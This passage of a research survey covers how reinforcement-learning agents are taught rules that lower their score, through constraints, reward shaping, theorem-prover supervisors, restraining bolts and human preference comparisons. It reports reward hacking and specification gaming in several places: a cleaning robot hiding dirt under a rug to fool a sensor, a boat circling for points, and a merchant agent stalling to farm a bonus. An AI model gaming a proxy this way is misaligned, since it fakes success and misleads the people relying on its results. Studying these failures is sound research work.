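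Constraints and strict priorities break other conditions on the list. Under a limit of 0.001 collisions per day, the car should prefer careful driving to reckless driving because only careful driving is allowed. Suppose instead that the car stays in the garage with probability 95% and otherwise drives. Reckless driving then averages 0.0005 collisions per day, which is within the limit, and it is now preferred because it has the higher value, 5.5 against 5. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure.

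Strict priority violates continuity. It ranks keeping the car in the garage above careful driving, and careful driving above reckless driving, so continuity requires some gamble between the garage and reckless driving to be exactly as good as careful driving. The only gamble with the same collision risk as careful driving keeps the car in the garage 99% of the time, and it is worse because its value is 1.1, compared with 100 for careful driving. Every other gamble has a different collision risk, so strict priority ranks it above or below careful driving on risk alone.

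So the disagreement is partly about ethics. A person who thinks that no benefit can justify any additional risk of a collision rejects continuity, and no finite number of points can fully represent that view. The theorem doesn't show that the view is mistaken, but the garage example suggests that few people hold it consistently, since nearly everyone accepts some risk in order to travel. Other moral views may conflict with completeness, for instance if justice and mercy sometimes can't be compared.

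Points can also match an agent's behaviour under a strict rule more easily than they can match its whole set of preferences. With a penalty of more than 1,000,000 points per collision, the car described in the table stays in its garage, just as it does under strict priority, even though the penalty would rank some gambles differently. In a fixed game with a limited number of policies, a large enough penalty can often select the same best policy as a strict rule.

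### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Penalties and bonuses can have side effects, and researchers know one way to avoid them completely. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that a designer can add extra reward without changing which policy is best, provided the extra reward has the form

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

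Here *s* is the state before a step, *s′* is the state after it, and Φ (phi) is a *potential*, which is any function that assigns a number to each state. The agent gains points when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses points when it moves back.

Suppose the potential in Kangaroo is the number of the floor the agent is on, and there is no discounting. Climbing a floor earns 1 extra point and dropping a floor loses 1, so an agent that repeatedly goes up and down gains nothing overall. The extra points help the agent discover that climbing leads to other rewards, but do not make climbing worthwhile in itself. The targets in CoastRunners lacked this property because the boat earned points on every lap and never lost them. Krakovna and colleagues explain the boat's circling this way.

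Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about how the environment works.

The theorem implies that a potential-based reward can't teach an agent to follow an ethical rule that lowers its score, because the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose the potential drops by 300 when Pac-Man eats a ghost. The agent loses 300 points immediately but gets them back when the game ends, because the potential must then return to zero. Eating ghosts is therefore still the best policy if it was before.

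A penalty that changes behaviour therefore cannot have this protection, so the designer must check for loopholes. In the apple game, an agent that has enough to survive loses 1 point of ethical reward for taking an apple from the box, which is more than the 0.7 it gains for donating one. If donating had earned more than 1, agents might have learned to repeatedly donate the same apple and take it back.

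### When is a proxy safe to maximise?

A rule that someone has turned into points is a proxy for what that person wanted, and the same is true of a game score. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when training on a proxy can never make things worse. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

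$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Switching from π to π′ would then look like progress but do harm. The Pac-Man score is a hackable proxy for anyone who wants a vegan agent, because an agent that succeeds while eating ghosts scores higher than one that succeeds without eating them.

The main example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the true ranking of any two sets of rooms. Leaving out the kitchen is safe in this case, although the robot earns nothing for cleaning it.

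That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen has a true value of 1 and a proxy value of 0. Cleaning only the attic, with probability one half, is worth 0.5 on both measures. The proxy therefore ranks the second policy higher even though its true value is lower.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the agent can use any policy based on the current state, including random ones, then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. The same holds if the agent is limited to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. But if the set of policies is finite, there is always some unhackable proxy that neither copies the true ranking nor treats all policies as equal.

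They infer that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable as a stand-in for broad human values. This is correct under their definition, which they acknowledge is demanding. A single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny or training would never reach them, so a hackable proxy may do no harm in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes the definition as particularly strict, and proves one of its own guarantees for a set of two policies, a trained one and a reference. This two-policy condition is much easier to satisfy but covers much less.

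### Two agents with the same proxy reward

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) measures the gap between a proxy and a true reward in a small experiment with another cleaning robot. The robot works in a room of 25 squares, with dirt on four of them and a bin on another. It can carry dirt to the bin, one piece at a time, or hide it under a rug. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts the squares that look clean, up to a maximum of 24. The true reward is the number of pieces of dirt that reach the bin.

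Osei trained one agent on the proxy alone, plus a potential-based reward to guide it around the room. A second agent also lost 2 points whenever it covered dirt, and 2 more if it was still holding dirt at the end. The results of a final test game were as follows.

| | Proxy only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 23 | 23 |
| True reward (out of 4) | 0 | 2 |
| Times it covered dirt | 2 | 0 |

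The proxy does not show that one agent cleaned up half the dirt and the other none. Osei also proves that, in this room, the number of penalised acts equals the rise in the sensor reading minus the number of pieces delivered. A hard cap on penalised acts would therefore guarantee a minimum of real cleaning for any rise in the reading, although Osei did not train an agent with such a cap. The proof works because each piece of dirt that stops showing on the sensor is under a rug, in the bin or in the agent's hands. It also depends on knowing every trick in advance, which designers of larger environments rarely do.

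The experiment is very weak evidence that penalties work. It compares one trained agent of each kind, on one layout, in one final game. The first agent trained for 500 games and the second for 800, and half of the second agent's training examples came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the first agent. The demonstrations may therefore have contributed as much as the penalty, and Osei reports no agent trained with only one of the two.

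The published figures don't fully agree either. Twenty squares look clean at the start, and in Osei's check of the proof the first agent raises the reading by 2, which gives 22, not 23. The same check records one penalised act by the second agent, although the paper says that agent's final policy neither hides nor abandons dirt.

A simpler test in the same paper is better evidence that the sensor can't distinguish delivering dirt from hiding it. Osei wrote two programs by hand, one that always hides dirt and one that always delivers it, and ran both on 20 random layouts. The hiding program averaged a proxy reward of 24.0 and a true reward of 0, while the delivering program averaged a proxy reward of 23.9 and a true reward of 3.6.

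## How have agents been taught to keep a rule that costs them points?

Software can detect every ghost that Pac-Man eats, so the rule against eating them is easier to enforce than honest cleaning. In the maze used by Noothigattu and colleagues, an agent that keeps the rule gives up as many as 800 of 2,170 points. Since 2018, researchers have tried several ways to make an agent keep the rule despite losing points. The methods differ mainly in how they convey the rule to the agent and how much the designer has to supply.

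### Learning the rule from examples

Noothigattu and colleagues gave their agent 100 recorded games in which the player avoided eating ghosts, without ever stating the rule. They used *inverse reinforcement learning* to infer the player's goals from these games. Inverse RL finds a reward that would explain observed behaviour, the reverse of ordinary RL, which finds behaviour that earns a given reward.

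The method assumed that the hidden reward depended on four events, and it estimated a weight for each. The weights below are approximate and are rescaled to about the same overall size as the game's own points.

| Event | Points in the game | Weight learned from the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | 10 | 3 |
| Winning | 500 | 53 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | −930 |
| Getting caught | −500 | −225 |

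A policy trained on the learned weights ate an average of 0.03 ghosts per game and scored 1,269 points. A policy trained on the score alone averaged 1,676.

The learned weights are very clear about ghosts but put little value on winning. People who demonstrate what not to do may be poor guides to scoring well, so the researchers kept both policies and trained an *orchestrator* to choose between them at every step. It is a contextual bandit, a learning method that picks one of several options using information about the current situation. Here the options were the two policies, and the information was the distance to the nearest edible ghost. After each choice, the bandit received a blend of the two rewards:

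$$\lambda \times \text{learned reward} + (1 - \lambda) \times \text{game points}$$

Each part also included the later reward expected under the corresponding policy. The designer chooses λ, which runs from 0 (only points matter) to 1 (only the learned rule matters).

The agent's behaviour changed abruptly as λ increased. It ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or below, and almost none when λ was above 0.22. Counting only immediate rewards shows roughly why there is a tipping point. Eating a ghost adds 200 × (1 − λ) and subtracts 930 × λ, and the two cancel when λ is about 0.18. The actual tipping point is a little higher, presumably because of later rewards.

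For moderate values of λ, the orchestrator used the score-seeking policy until Pac-Man ate a power pellet, switched to the rule-keeping policy while any ghost was edible, and then switched back. The researchers combined two policies, instead of adding the two rewards together, mainly so that an observer could see which policy was in control. An observer still cannot see why either policy chooses a particular move.

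The examples came from a trained agent rather than from people. The researchers penalised the agent 1,000 points for each ghost it ate, then made 3% of its moves random to imitate human error. They had therefore turned the rule into points before inverse RL began. They also put "ghosts eaten" on the list of four events, so the method had to learn how much weight to give eating ghosts but did not have to identify it as relevant. The experiment is good evidence that inverse RL can recover a simple rule from slightly noisy play, but much weaker evidence that it could learn one from people who disagree about what the rule is.

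### Checking every move with a theorem prover

A rule learned from examples is hard to read and hard to change. In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wrote the rule down instead. Their *normative supervisor* checks every move of an agent that has already learned to play for points. It resembles a shield, but it uses a logic designed for obligations, permissions and exceptions. At each step, it works as follows:

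1. The agent sends the supervisor the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are edible, and the list of possible moves.
2. The supervisor translates this into logical statements and adds the rules in force.
3. A theorem prover, which derives conclusions from logical statements, works out which moves the rules forbid.
4. The agent takes the move it rates highest among the remaining ones.
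5. If the rules forbid every move, the supervisor gives each move a score, the number of rules it keeps minus the number it breaks, and the agent chooses among the best.

The designer needs no examples or retraining but has to define the rule in terms of the game's moves. The program works only with positions and directions, so it can't apply "Do not eat ghosts" directly. The researchers therefore added definitions. One of them counts moving north as eating a ghost if an edible ghost is within one step of the square to the north. This is deliberately cautious, because the ghosts move at random and their next positions can't be predicted.

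In a first test of 100 games, the supervised agent ate no ghosts. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of 1,000 games with an agent that had trained for longer. This agent ate 1.74 ghosts per game without supervision and 0.043 with it, or 43 in all. Supervision lowered its average score from 1,608 to 1,210, but its win rate barely changed, from 90.9% to 90.7%.

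The supervisor records every breach. Most happened when two edible ghosts closed in on Pac-Man from both ends of a corridor, so that every available move, including standing still, counted as eating one. The researchers proved that only one other kind of position in this maze leaves no permitted move, in which a single ghost blocks the way out of a dead end. The supervisor detects these traps only when it is too late to avoid them.

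The "vegetarian" variant forbids eating only the blue ghost, so a trap between two ghosts is no longer a problem. In the first 100 games the agent still ate one blue ghost. Pac-Man and the ghost had entered a power pellet's square at the same moment, and the game made the ghost edible before it processed the collision, so Pac-Man ate it. No rule had forbidden the move, because the ghost was not yet edible when the supervisor checked. The researchers used the record to add a rule that kept Pac-Man out of four risky spots when a ghost was near, and the next 100 games had no breaches. But in the later runs of 1,000 games, the better-trained agent ate no blue ghosts with or without the extra rule, so the rule may not be what prevented the breaches.

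### When obedience costs the game

To prevent traps, Neufeld and colleagues (2022) forbade Pac-Man to eat power pellets, since ghosts are edible only after it eats one. The agent ate no ghosts in 1,000 games, but it won only 13.9% of them. Winning didn't require the power pellets, which don't count towards clearing the maze, but the agent's policy didn't account for the new rule and kept steering towards them. Each time the supervisor blocked the move, the agent took its second choice, which was sometimes to stand still, and it could stay there until a ghost caught it. A stricter version closed off whole regions around the pellets, and the agent lost every game because those regions contained ordinary food that Pac-Man had to eat.

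Pac-Man broke the rule against eating ghosts more often when the rule included permissions. In one variant, it had to spare all ghosts, but once it had eaten one it was free to eat the rest. Over 1,000 games it broke this rule 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. In another, eating a ghost gave it permission to eat the same ghost again, and it broke the rule 57 times. Without permissions, it had broken the rule 43 times. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that the agent learned from the points it earned for permitted ghosts and put itself more often in positions where a first breach was unavoidable. However, differences of 12 and 14 breaches are small enough to be chance.

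### Using the theorem prover in training

Both difficulties come from keeping the rule separate from learning. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* moves the theorem prover into training. After each move, the software checks whether the rules forbade it and, if so, subtracts a point from a second, ethical total. The agent learns one set of estimates for the game's points and another for the ethical total, and uses both to choose its moves.

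The paper proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies count as ethical, because doubling the penalty just doubles every policy's ethical total. But an agent that adds its ethical total to its game score still needs a large enough weight on the ethical total.

The experiments compared agents with and without these penalties, and with and without the supervisor blocking moves during play. They used a 15-square maze with one ghost and a larger maze with two.

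| Training | Supervisor during play | Ghosts per game, tiny maze | Games won | Ghosts per game, larger maze | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | No | 0.851 | 68.5% | 1.669 | 90.8% |
| Points and penalties | No | 0.142 | 82.0% | 0.034 | 91.9% |
| Points only | Yes | 0 | 46.6% | 0.043 | 91.1% |
| Points and penalties | Yes | 0.001 | 86.3% | 0.021 | 90.4% |

In the tiny maze, the supervisor stopped an untaught agent from eating ghosts but badly disrupted its play. An agent trained with penalties won more games but still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. Combining the two methods worked best, with an average score of 448, slightly higher than the 442 of the agent that ate ghosts freely. In the larger maze, the combination ate the fewest ghosts, although the supervisor alone did not reduce the untaught agent's wins there.

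The same paper tried strict priority, where the ethical total always comes first. In the larger maze, that agent spent the whole game at its starting position, where it could not eat a ghost even by accident.

An agent also can't learn a rule that depends on something it can't perceive. When the researcher gave Pac-Man permission to eat the blue ghost, the agent still spared both the blue and orange ghosts, because its description of the maze included the number of nearby ghosts but not their colour. After the researcher added colour, the agent ate an average of 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game.

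Another approach plans ahead to find the smallest change to an agent's decisions that would keep the rule. Adam and Eiter introduced these changes, called *policy fixes*, in 2025. OFTEN-DEEPRL, from the same year, builds them into a neural network's policy. According to Neufeld and colleagues, who compared their own 2026 method with both, these methods need the designer to supply a simplified model of how the game works. They also handle only rules that apply continuously, such as never eating a ghost, and not duties to do something by a deadline.

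### Why rewarding good behaviour failed

In the original *restraining bolt*, named after a Star Wars device that keeps droids obedient, a designer writes a requirement in a formal language, and the agent earns a bonus whenever its behaviour so far satisfies it. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found that this method goes wrong when a rule applies only in certain situations.

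In the game Travelling Merchant, an agent gathers wood and ore and carries them to a market. Suppose the rule is "at a tree, do not cut wood". An agent that is nowhere near a tree satisfies this rule, so it earns the bonus for keeping the rule at every step and can collect more bonuses by making the game last longer. In the experiments, agents prolonged the game and got stuck going round in circles.

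A worked example shows that a better choice of bonus can't always solve this. The merchant gets 50 points for gathering a resource and 100 for delivering it. Bandits hold it in a dangerous area, where it can fight its way out or keep making escape attempts, which always fail. After 15 attempts the game ends with a loss of 50 points. Let *r* be the bonus per step and γ the discount factor. The values of three policies are

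$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{obey and deliver ore:} \quad & 50\gamma^2 + 100\gamma^{10} + r(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{9}) \\
\text{cut wood as well:} \quad & 50\gamma^2 + 50\gamma^4 + 200\gamma^{10} + r(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{9}) - r\gamma^4 \\
\text{stay with the bandits:} \quad & r(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{14}) - 50\gamma^{15}
\end{aligned}
$$

With γ at 0.9, no bonus *r* makes obeying better than both cutting wood and staying with the bandits. To beat cutting wood, *r* must be more than about 103. To beat staying with the bandits, it must be less than about 60, because a merchant who stalls there collects the bonus for five extra steps.

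The ethical reward could be exploited in the same way as a game score. Like the boat circling its lagoon, the merchant had found a repeatable source of points unrelated to the reward's purpose. The same could happen in Pac-Man. If Pac-Man earned 5 points for every step on which it ate no ghost, this would outweigh the 1-point time penalty, and it could gain points by leaving the last pellet uneaten.

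### Penalties that follow a violation

Neufeld and colleagues therefore reversed the method. Their *normative restraining bolt* specifies how an agent can break the rule and subtracts points when it does. Obeying the rule earns no extra points, so the agent has no reason to prolong the game. In the merchant example, any penalty above 103, however large, makes obeying the best of the three policies.

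The descriptions use *linear temporal logic*, which adds ideas such as "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Written this way, a breach of the vegan rule is

$$\Diamond\,(\text{eat a ghost})$$

The diamond means "at some point". The "hungry" rule, under which Pac-Man must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, needs a longer description:

$$\Diamond\,\big(\text{score } 0 \;\wedge\; (\neg\,\text{eat a ghost} \;\;\mathcal{U}\;\; \text{score } 100)\big)$$

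Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and 𝒰 means "until". The formula describes a game in which the score is 0 at some point, and from then on Pac-Man eats no ghost until the score is 100. Software converts each formula into an automaton, and the agent loses points whenever the automaton detects a breach.

The researchers return the automaton to an earlier state after each violation, so that the agent still has a reason to avoid the next one. A formula for breaking a rule "at some point" stays true for the rest of the game after the first breach, so an unmodified automaton would stay in its violation state. The agent would then face the same punishment whatever it did next.

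Designers can add an exception to a rule by returning the penalty when the exception applies. In one test, the merchant lost 100 points for cutting wood, but a second formula gave back 100 if it was carrying no wood. After training, the merchant cut wood exactly once.

The designer has to supply the formulas, the software that recognises events such as eating a ghost, and the size of each penalty. In 2024, the researchers chose the penalties by trial and error. In 2025, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan calculated them instead, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*. They treated each norm as a separate objective with its own estimates, so a designer can switch a norm off after training by setting its weight to zero. If the norms never conflict, a fully compliant policy provably has the lowest possible *discounted* number of violations. This is slightly weaker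 than guaranteeing the fewest violations, because later breaches count for less, and two of them could count for less than one early breach.

The calculation needs far too much memory for Pac-Man, so in 2026 Neufeld and colleagues went back to searching for penalties, this time automatically. For each collection of rules, the search tried 100 sets of penalties and trained five agents with each set. An agent that needs 20 million steps takes about five hours to train on one processor core, so a search with such agents takes roughly 2,500 core-hours. The researchers then trained 20 new agents with the chosen penalties and tested each for 10,000 games. Using new agents guards against reporting a result that looked good only because it was the luckiest of 100.

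### More wins and fewer points

The 2026 experiments used DQN and a second standard algorithm, *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly in small steps. The table shows their results for the vegan rule and those of the two planning methods.

| Agent | Ghosts per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no rule | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| PPO, no rule | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
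| DQN, restraining bolt | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| PPO, restraining bolt | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 89% | 825 |
| Policy fixes | 0.19 | 88% | 793 |

The unrestricted agents ate nearly all four ghosts available in each game. With the restraining bolt, DQN ate about one ghost every 112 games and PPO about one every 208. Both ate fewer than the planning methods allowed, although Neufeld and colleagues gave their agents more training. The advantage was less clear for the vegetarian rule, which OFTEN-DEEPRL broke less often than DQN (0.03 times per game against 0.053).

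The vegan DQN agent scored 42% lower than the unrestricted one, but it cleared the maze in 93% of games, compared with 84%. Its score was lower because of the points for ghosts. The unrestricted agent earned about 742 points per game from ghosts and 748 from everything else. The vegan agent earned 867 from everything else, about 119 more. Winning is worth 1,000 points more than getting caught, so the extra wins account for about 89 of those 119 points.

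The paper does not explain why the vegan agent won more often. A likely reason is that chasing ghosts is dangerous, since an edible ghost can turn deadly again just as Pac-Man reaches it. Eating ghosts earns points but doesn't help clear the maze. Results from other mazes fit this explanation. In the tiny maze, where ghosts are hard to avoid, agents trained with penalties also won more games, while in the large maze with 97 dots the rule made little difference. But the 2026 comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the unrestricted DQN agent trained for 20 million steps and the vegan one for 2.5 million.

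The vegan rule, then, did not make Pac-Man worse at clearing the maze and probably helped. The points the vegan agent gave up were therefore a poor measure of what it sacrificed, and the rule was a fairly easy test of whether an agent can put a rule ahead of its task. The ban on power pellets was a harder test, because obeying it eliminated most of the supervised agent's wins.

### When two rules conflict

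Pac-Man can't obey both the hungry and vegan rules in a game where he scores 100 points. Neufeld and colleagues ranked the hungry rule higher, so the best an agent could do was eat one ghost early and spare the rest. In another version, Pac-Man also had to stand still for a turn after eating a ghost.

| Rules | Algorithm | Games in which it broke the hungry rule | Ghosts per game | Games won | Average score |
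|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | 4% | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry and vegan | DQN | 41% | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
| Hungry, vegan and pause | PPO | 3% | 1.10 | 90% | 1,030 |
| Hungry, vegan and pause | DQN | 12% | 0.86 | 77% | 856 |

PPO came close to the ideal of eating one ghost per game. DQN ate almost no ghosts, but it broke the more important rule in two games out of five and won only 18% of its games.

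DQN kept the hungry rule in 59% of games, but in most of these it played too badly to reach the deadline for eating a ghost. It ate a ghost in at most 9% of games, so in at least half of all games it neither ate a ghost nor broke the rule, which is possible only if its score never reached 100. Counting violations alone would have recorded these games as successes.

DQN was at a disadvantage in this test because the researchers had searched for penalties using PPO and then reused them for DQN. Penalties that work for one algorithm may not work for another, even in the same maze with the same rules.

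When two rules conflict, relaxing strict priority can greatly reduce breaches of the lower-ranked rule while only slightly increasing breaches of the higher-ranked one. The researchers examined a case in which Pac-Man had to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points but was allowed to eat only the blue one. (In the earlier vegetarian games, the blue ghost was the forbidden one.) An agent can keep both rules by finding the blue ghost in time, but sometimes the orange ghost is closer. The researchers rated sets of penalties with their formula, which gives more weight to higher-ranked rules, and varied how much more. As they moved towards strict priority for the rule that Pac-Man must eat a ghost, breaches of that rule fell only slightly, while the agent ate many more orange ghosts.

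These ratings depend on how well the search chose the penalties. With the penalties it chose for the same pair of rules, DQN broke the hungry rule in 17% of games and ate 0.21 orange ghosts per game. An alternative set of penalties cut these figures to 8% and 0.05, but also lowered the score by about 40 points.

### Duties that arise after a violation

The requirement to pause after eating a ghost is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, a duty that applies only to someone who has broken another rule. Philosophers know the problem from the "gentle murder" paradox, in which Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently. Many simple logics handle this badly because they cannot describe what an agent should do after it has broken a rule.

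In 2022, Neufeld and colleagues gave the normative supervisor a version of this rule that required Pac-Man to stand still if it was going to eat a ghost. They examined a position from an earlier game in which every option, including standing still, broke the vegan rule. Without the new rule, moving and standing still counted as equally bad. With it, moving broke two rules and standing still broke one, so the supervisor recommended standing still. The example shows how the reasoning works, but it covers only one position.

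Using the theorem prover to judge the agent's actions during training did not solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* explains that an agent that had already broken the main rule would get the same penalty whether or not it then followed the second duty, so it would have no reason to learn that duty.

Restraining bolts avoid this by attaching a separate penalty to each rule. Neufeld and colleagues tested the idea with a "pacifist" merchant, which lost 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods when bandits attacked. The map forced the merchant through one dangerous area, where it gave up its goods. It then took a detour around the next. The automaton reset after the first breach, so entering the second area still carried a penalty.

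The Pac-Man results are stronger evidence because they cover many agents and games. PPO ate about 1.1 ghosts per game and skipped the required pause after roughly three in every thousand of them. DQN never skipped it. Adding this third rule also raised DQN's win rate from 18% to 77%, which the paper doesn't explain. The pause itself is unlikely to help much, and the new search may simply have happened to find penalties that suited DQN better.

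### Learning the rules from the screen

In all the 2026 tests described so far, the agents received a list of 83 facts about the game, such as where the ghosts were. Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN on images of the maze, together with the states of the automata. The images were greyscale and a third of their original height and width, and the agent saw two at a time so that it could detect movement.

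For the vegan rule, this worked even better than the list of facts. The agents ate 0.0009 ghosts per game, about one every 1,100 games, and won 88% of the time. The vegetarian rule was harder, and the agents ate 0.10 forbidden ghosts per game, almost twice as many as before. Edible ghosts turn very pale shades of orange and blue, which are hard to tell apart.

With the hungry rule alone, agents trained on images won only 65% of games on average, although the best attempt reached 86%. When the hungry and vegan rules conflicted, training produced no agent that played well. The researchers blame the delay before the hungry rule's penalty, which comes only when the score reaches 100. From images alone, the agents could not work out which earlier decision had caused the loss.

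Even in these tests, only the agent had to rely on images. The software that imposed the penalties read events such as eating a ghost directly from the game. Outside a game, a program would have to recognise such events itself, and Neufeld and colleagues warn that it would sometimes punish agents for things they had not done and miss real violations.

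## Can human judgement replace the score?

Neufeld and colleagues needed software that could detect each breach of a rule. A person can often do this by watching, and can also object to behaviour that nobody thought to forbid, such as a boat going round in circles. But an Atari agent may train for 50 million steps, far more than anyone could watch. Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore asked people for only a few thousand judgements in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained a second neural network, the *reward model*, to predict how people would judge everything else, and the agent trained on these predictions instead of the score.

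The people only had to recognise better play. They didn't have to block bad moves in time, as the overseers in Road Runner did, or play the game well enough to give demonstrations.

### From comparisons to a reward

Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent plays, and the system cuts short clips from its games. In Atari, each clip lasts about 1.7 seconds.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the system discards the pair.
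3. The software adjusts the reward model to fit the person's answers.
4. The agent trains on the rewards that the model predicts, and its new games supply the next clips.

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave more consistent answers that way than when they marked each clip separately. To turn the answers into a reward, the researchers used the *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard formula for estimating strengths from pairwise contests. Let *R(A)* be the sum of the rewards that the model predicts over clip A. The formula then gives the probability that a person prefers A to B:

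$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Suppose the model's totals are 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B. It predicts that the person will choose A with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or 73%. If the person chooses B, training lowers the rewards in A and raises those in B. If the totals became 1.6 and 1.4, for example, the predicted probability of A would fall to 55%. After thousands of such corrections, the model gives high rewards to the kinds of moments that people prefer. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two totals, as with Elo ratings in chess, so adding 10 to both would not change it.

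People also make mistakes, so the researchers assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random. This keeps a single odd choice from affecting the model too much.

### What people taught the agents

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They blacked out the on-screen score and gave the agent no signal when it lost a life or when a game ended. For each game, contractors made 5,500 comparisons in about five hours. The researchers also ran versions with simulated labels, in which software always chose the clip that had earned more points.

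Agents trained on simulated labels matched or nearly matched score-trained agents in Beam Rider and Pong, and eventually came close in Seaquest and Q\*bert. They improved a good deal in Breakout and Space Invaders but did not match the score-trained agents. Human labels were usually as useful as simulated ones or slightly less so. They failed most clearly in Q\*bert, where the agent never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

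In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on human judgements outscored one that used the same type of algorithm but trained on the score. The player has to overtake other cars, which an agent exploring at random seldom manages. The contractors tended to prefer any clip in which the agent made progress towards passing a car, so it could learn from their choices before it could overtake. However, its results were only comparable to DQN's, so much of the advantage came from helping an algorithm that explored poorly. The researchers also did only one run per game with real people.

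These experiments mostly test whether people can pass on the goal that the score already represents. The contractors played each game for five minutes before receiving a short guide to good and bad play. In the Space Invaders guide, shooting enemy ships was good and getting shot was "very bad". The researchers told them to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got into that situation. A contractor following that instruction could enforce a rule against eating ghosts, but not one that depends on what Pac-Man did a minute ago. The reward model had the same limitation, because it scored each moment from the last four frames.

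In one smaller experiment, the researchers trained an agent playing Enduro to keep its car level with the others instead of overtaking them, a goal that conflicted with the score. After about 1,300 of their own comparisons, the agent stayed almost exactly level for much of the game, although changes in the background confused it. This is the closest the study came to teaching a norm that lowers the score. It shows that comparisons can convey such a goal, but the paper does not report how often the agent still overtook cars.

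The method can also help when a goal is easy to recognise but hard to write down. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, and it produced a less elegant backflip.

### Adding demonstrations

Comparing clips is of little use if the agent achieves nothing in any of them, as may happen in Montezuma's Revenge when an agent moves at random. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) therefore first trained the agent to imitate recordings of expert play, usually four to seven per game. The agent then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons in the same way as before. At the contractors' speed of about 750 an hour, 6,800 comparisons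 take roughly nine hours, and they cover less than 1% of the agent's play.

The researchers kept six of the earlier games, dropped Space Invaders because they had no demonstrations for it, and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which all require a lot of exploration. Most runs used simulated labels. In some runs, the software created extra comparisons by pairing a clip of the agent with a clip of the expert and marking the expert's clip as better.

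Combining comparisons with demonstrations beat pure imitation in at least seven of the nine games. Without demonstrations, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Enduro, demonstrations made the agent worse because the expert played badly.

The table compares agents that learned from demonstrations and simulated comparisons with agents that had the same demonstrations and trained on the real score.

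| Game | Learned reward | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

The learned reward did better in Pong and Private Eye and worse in the other seven games. The result is still impressive for an agent that gets feedback on so little of its play.

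Seaquest shows a weakness in learning from comparisons. The agent never learned to surface for oxygen, because it could gain more by staying down and shooting than it lost from the small penalty when the game ended. Comparisons also failed to convey how much more a player earns by bringing divers to the surface than by shooting enemies. Ibarz and colleagues explain that a person who prefers 11 points to 10 gives the same answer as one who prefers 100 to 10. The model can learn the size of the gap only if it happens to see comparisons with rewards in between.

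Anyone who taught a norm by comparing short clips would face the same problem. A person who always prefers the clip in which Pac-Man spares the ghost shows that they consider eating a ghost worse than missing a few dots. But Pac-Man can't eat 40 dots in a 1.7-second clip, so the person can't directly show whether sparing the ghost is worth missing that many.

### When people's preferences misfire

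Replacing the simulated labels with labels from real people improved play only in Beam Rider. It made little difference in most games and clearly worsened play in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Between 5% and 10% of people's labels were mistakes, but these did serious damage only in Montezuma's Revenge. Play also suffered because people wanted something slightly different from the score.

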